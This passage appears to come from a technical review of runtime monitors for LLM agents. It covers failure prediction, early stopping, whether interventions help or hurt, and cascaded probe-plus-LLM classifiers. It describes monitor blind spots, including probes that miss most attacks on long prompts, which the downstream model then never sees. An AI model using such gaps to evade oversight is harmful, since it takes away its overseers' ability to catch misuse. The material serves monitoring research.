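Saving tokens is useful if the agent can do more with them elsewhere. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tests this by replaying recorded software repairs under a fixed token budget. The program picks a task, draws one of its recorded runs at random, and subtracts the tokens that run used from the budget. If the run succeeded, the task counts as solved and leaves the pool. The aim is to solve as many tasks as possible.

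EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues compared two ways to save tokens. An allocation policy picks the tasks with the best estimated chance of success per token, and its estimates start from another model's results on the same tasks. A stopping policy takes the tasks in order and ends a run after five turns if a monitor predicts failure. The monitor reads the agent's visible actions, not its hidden states.

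On 250 tasks with Laguna-XS.2, the stopping policy solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the allocation policy, depending on the budget. It did no better than taking the tasks in turn and finishing every run. With the monitor added, the allocation policy solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks, a difference that could be due to chance. Allocation itself clearly helped. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of 2 million tokens, it solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 for taking them in turn.

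The team then simulated monitors of different quality to find out when stopping would help. To help, a monitor added to the allocation policy needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 at a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 at 5 million. Actual early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55. With Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor did not help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. Stopping probably helps less at small budgets because the program uses them on easy tasks, where few runs fail.

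These thresholds apply to stopping software repairs after five turns. Later alarms may do better. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues mention the system FailFast–RestartSmart, which raises no alarms in the first 20 steps and used 14.6 to 20.4 percent fewer tokens at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The allocation policy also had information that a new deployment may lack, including the average number of tokens each task used and a similar model's success rates.

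The replay doesn't contradict the savings Ruan and colleagues reported, because they compared stopping runs early with finishing every run, while the strongest alternative in the replay was choosing better tasks. Their probes may partly detect hard tasks. If so, a program could save even more by not starting those tasks.

### When an accurate alarm does harm

A program can also let the run continue and try to correct the agent. In Vasudev and colleagues' experiment, such corrections cost MiniMax-M2.1 26 percentage points on HotpotQA despite an accurate critic. The team explains such results by counting rescued and ruined runs. If *p* is the share of tasks that the agent fails without a monitor, *r* the share of those failures that the intervention rescues, and *d* the share of successes that it ruins, then

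change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In one round of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B answered 58 correctly on its own. The interventions corrected 7 of its 42 failures but turned 11 of its 58 successes into failures, a net loss of four correct answers. Interventions improve accuracy only if the agent's failure rate without them, *p*, is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *r* is the share of failures they correct and *d* is the share of successes they turn into failures. Here *r* is 17 percent and *d* is 19 percent, so the agent would have to fail more than about 53 percent of the time for the interventions to help.

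In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen3-8B failed 89 percent of the time. The estimates of *r* and *d* were 12 and 56 percent, which put the threshold at 82 percent, so the formula predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, adding a warning to the agent's context did raise its success rate, from 5.8 to 8.6 percent.

Vasudev and colleagues sensibly recommend such a pilot before any deployment, but 50 tasks may not be enough. An agent that succeeds 11 percent of the time succeeds only five or six times in 50 runs, so the estimate of *d* would be rough even with several runs per task. Undoing the agent's latest action gained 4.7 points in the pilot but only 1.1 to 2.1 points on the full set. The paper's combined counts for HotpotQA and GAIA, another benchmark, are also unreliable. They list 58 rescued and 13 ruined runs for GLM-4.7, which would be a clear gain, but the main results show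 no gain for that model on either benchmark.

Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds with Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, and all of them gave a lower success rate (43 to 54 percent) than running without a monitor (57 percent). Even with perfect prediction, intervening only in runs that would otherwise fail would have raised the success rate by only 4 to 8 points, depending on the model. Running each task twice and always picking the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, but that requires a second run and a perfect judge.

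One alarm can also lead to more. An agent was asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2* and identified the answer immediately. The critic predicted failure, so the agent started a search, which set off another alarm. The agent ran out of steps without giving an answer. With MiniMax, the share of runs that ended this way rose from 3 to 46 percent.

Waiting reduces this harm but can also remove the benefit. When the program allowed interventions only after step 5, Qwen3-8B scored 53 percent on HotpotQA, about as high as with the critic's best threshold. On ALFWorld, the same restriction on undoing actions lowered its success rate to 4.3 percent, below the 5.8 percent without a monitor.

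### Stopping, advising or alerting a person

How much harm a false alarm does depends on what the program does in response. If it stops a healthy run, it loses the work done so far and has to start again. Suppose it stops a 50-step run after step 10, and half of all attempts at this task succeed. If the run was going to fail, stopping saves 40 steps. If it was going to succeed, the program now needs an average of 100 more steps to get a success instead of 40, so the false alarm adds 60 steps. Stopping therefore saves steps on average only if more than 60 percent of the alarms are right, whereas random alarms would be right 50 percent of the time. If no second attempt is possible, a false alarm loses the whole result.

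Guidance is less disruptive because the agent keeps its work and can ignore bad advice. Khan and Khan used this response, which they call whisper mode, in all their experiments. But the HotpotQA results show that agents may abandon a correct answer when a program merely suggests that something is wrong. Asking the agent to check its evidence, as in Xu and colleagues' correction loop, is probably less risky than telling it to change course.

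Khan and Khan also describe a surface mode, in which a person receives the alarm and decides what to do. If the agent keeps working in the meantime, a false alarm doesn't disrupt the run, but it takes up the person's time. In the example with 135 alarms per 1,000 steps, a person who spends two minutes on each alarm would need 4.5 hours. An agent that writes 324 tokens per step at 5 milliseconds per token would write all 1,000 steps in 27 minutes. Alerting a person therefore suits monitors that rarely go off, or tasks where a mistake would have very serious consequences.

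Because stopping a run by mistake does more harm than asking an unnecessary question, a program can use more than one threshold. It could send the agent a question at a moderate score and stop the run only at a very high one.

### A probe first, then self-assessment

The two monitors can also work in sequence. The probe reads every step, and the program requests a status report only when the probe raises an alarm. The report gives a reason and some guidance, which the probe can't.

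If the probe raises an alarm on 10 percent of steps, asking for a report only after an alarm requires a fifth as many status prompts as a check every two steps. With steps of 324 tokens and replies of 80 tokens, the replies add an average of 8 tokens per step. That is about 2.4 percent of all written tokens (8/332), compared with 11 percent for a check every two steps. Capturing the hidden states adds its own overhead, probably 1 or 2 percent with suitable software.

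However, the pair can detect no more degraded steps than the probe alone, because both monitors have to raise an alarm. How much requiring both improves the alarms depends on whether the monitors make the same mistakes. The table uses the earlier example of an agent with 5 percent degraded steps. Self-assessment is assumed to perform as well as the probe, detecting 80 percent of degraded steps and wrongly flagging 10 percent of healthy ones. The sensitive probe has a lower threshold, so it detects 95 percent of degraded steps and wrongly flags 30 percent of healthy ones.

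| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are right | Reports' share of written tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 80% | 10% | 30% | 0% |
| Both, independent errors | 64% | 1% | 77% | 3.2% |
| Both, identical errors | 80% | 10% | 30% | 3.2% |
| Sensitive probe and self-assessment, independent errors | 76% | 3% | 57% | 7.6% |

If the two monitors' errors are independent, the status report removes nine out of ten false alarms. Detection also drops considerably, but lowering the probe's threshold recovers most of the loss, though it requires more calls. If the errors are identical, the status reports use tokens without filtering out anything.

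Khan and Khan trained their probe on the self-assessment monitor's labels, so the two monitors are likely to share many errors. Checking the probe against the self-assessment monitor can still correct mistakes that come from the probe's small training set, but it won't detect kinds of failure that neither monitor recognizes.

A program can look for cases the probe misses by asking the model to assess a random 2 percent of the steps that the probe doesn't flag. This adds about 0.5 percent to the tokens the model writes, and it reveals steps that self-assessment flags but the probe doesn't. People have to label some of the steps to find problems that both monitors miss.

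### Evidence from Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested a similar pairing for a different purpose, detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their system passes requests that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends only those in between to a language model. Because high scores need no confirmation, the system doesn't have to miss cases the way a pair does when both monitors must agree.

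To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a system that sends every request to the language model. They then let the probe decide the requests with the lowest and highest probe scores, at each step extending whichever range adds the fewest errors per language model call saved. They note that errors can fall during this process, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

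The best combination of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the improvement in accuracy is uncertain. The savings are much clearer, although the paper is inconsistent about their size. It puts the share of requests sent to Flash at 8 percent in one place and about 3 percent in another. The lower figure fits one-fiftieth of the cost better, unless those requests were unusually short.

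The pairing also had an advantage over Khan and Khan's monitors. Many of the probe's training labels came from cybersecurity experts rather than from the language model that gives the second opinion, so the two classifiers could make different mistakes.

Such a system can fail on long inputs. On very long prompts, an attention probe missed 88 percent of attacks, only slightly fewer than the averaging probe described earlier, and raised no false alarms on harmless prompts. Flash missed only 6 percent of the long attacks when it read every prompt. In a combined system, however, the language model never receives attacks that the probe scores below the lower threshold.

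Training the attention probe on long prompts reduced its misses to 1.3 percent but made training 22 times as expensive. The probe described earlier, which uses ten-token averages, did nearly as well without that expense. An agent's record grows with every step, so a probe used to trigger status reports needs testing on runs as long as those it will monitor. Kramár and colleagues studied only inputs to the model and did not test whether a monitor can flag a response partway through.
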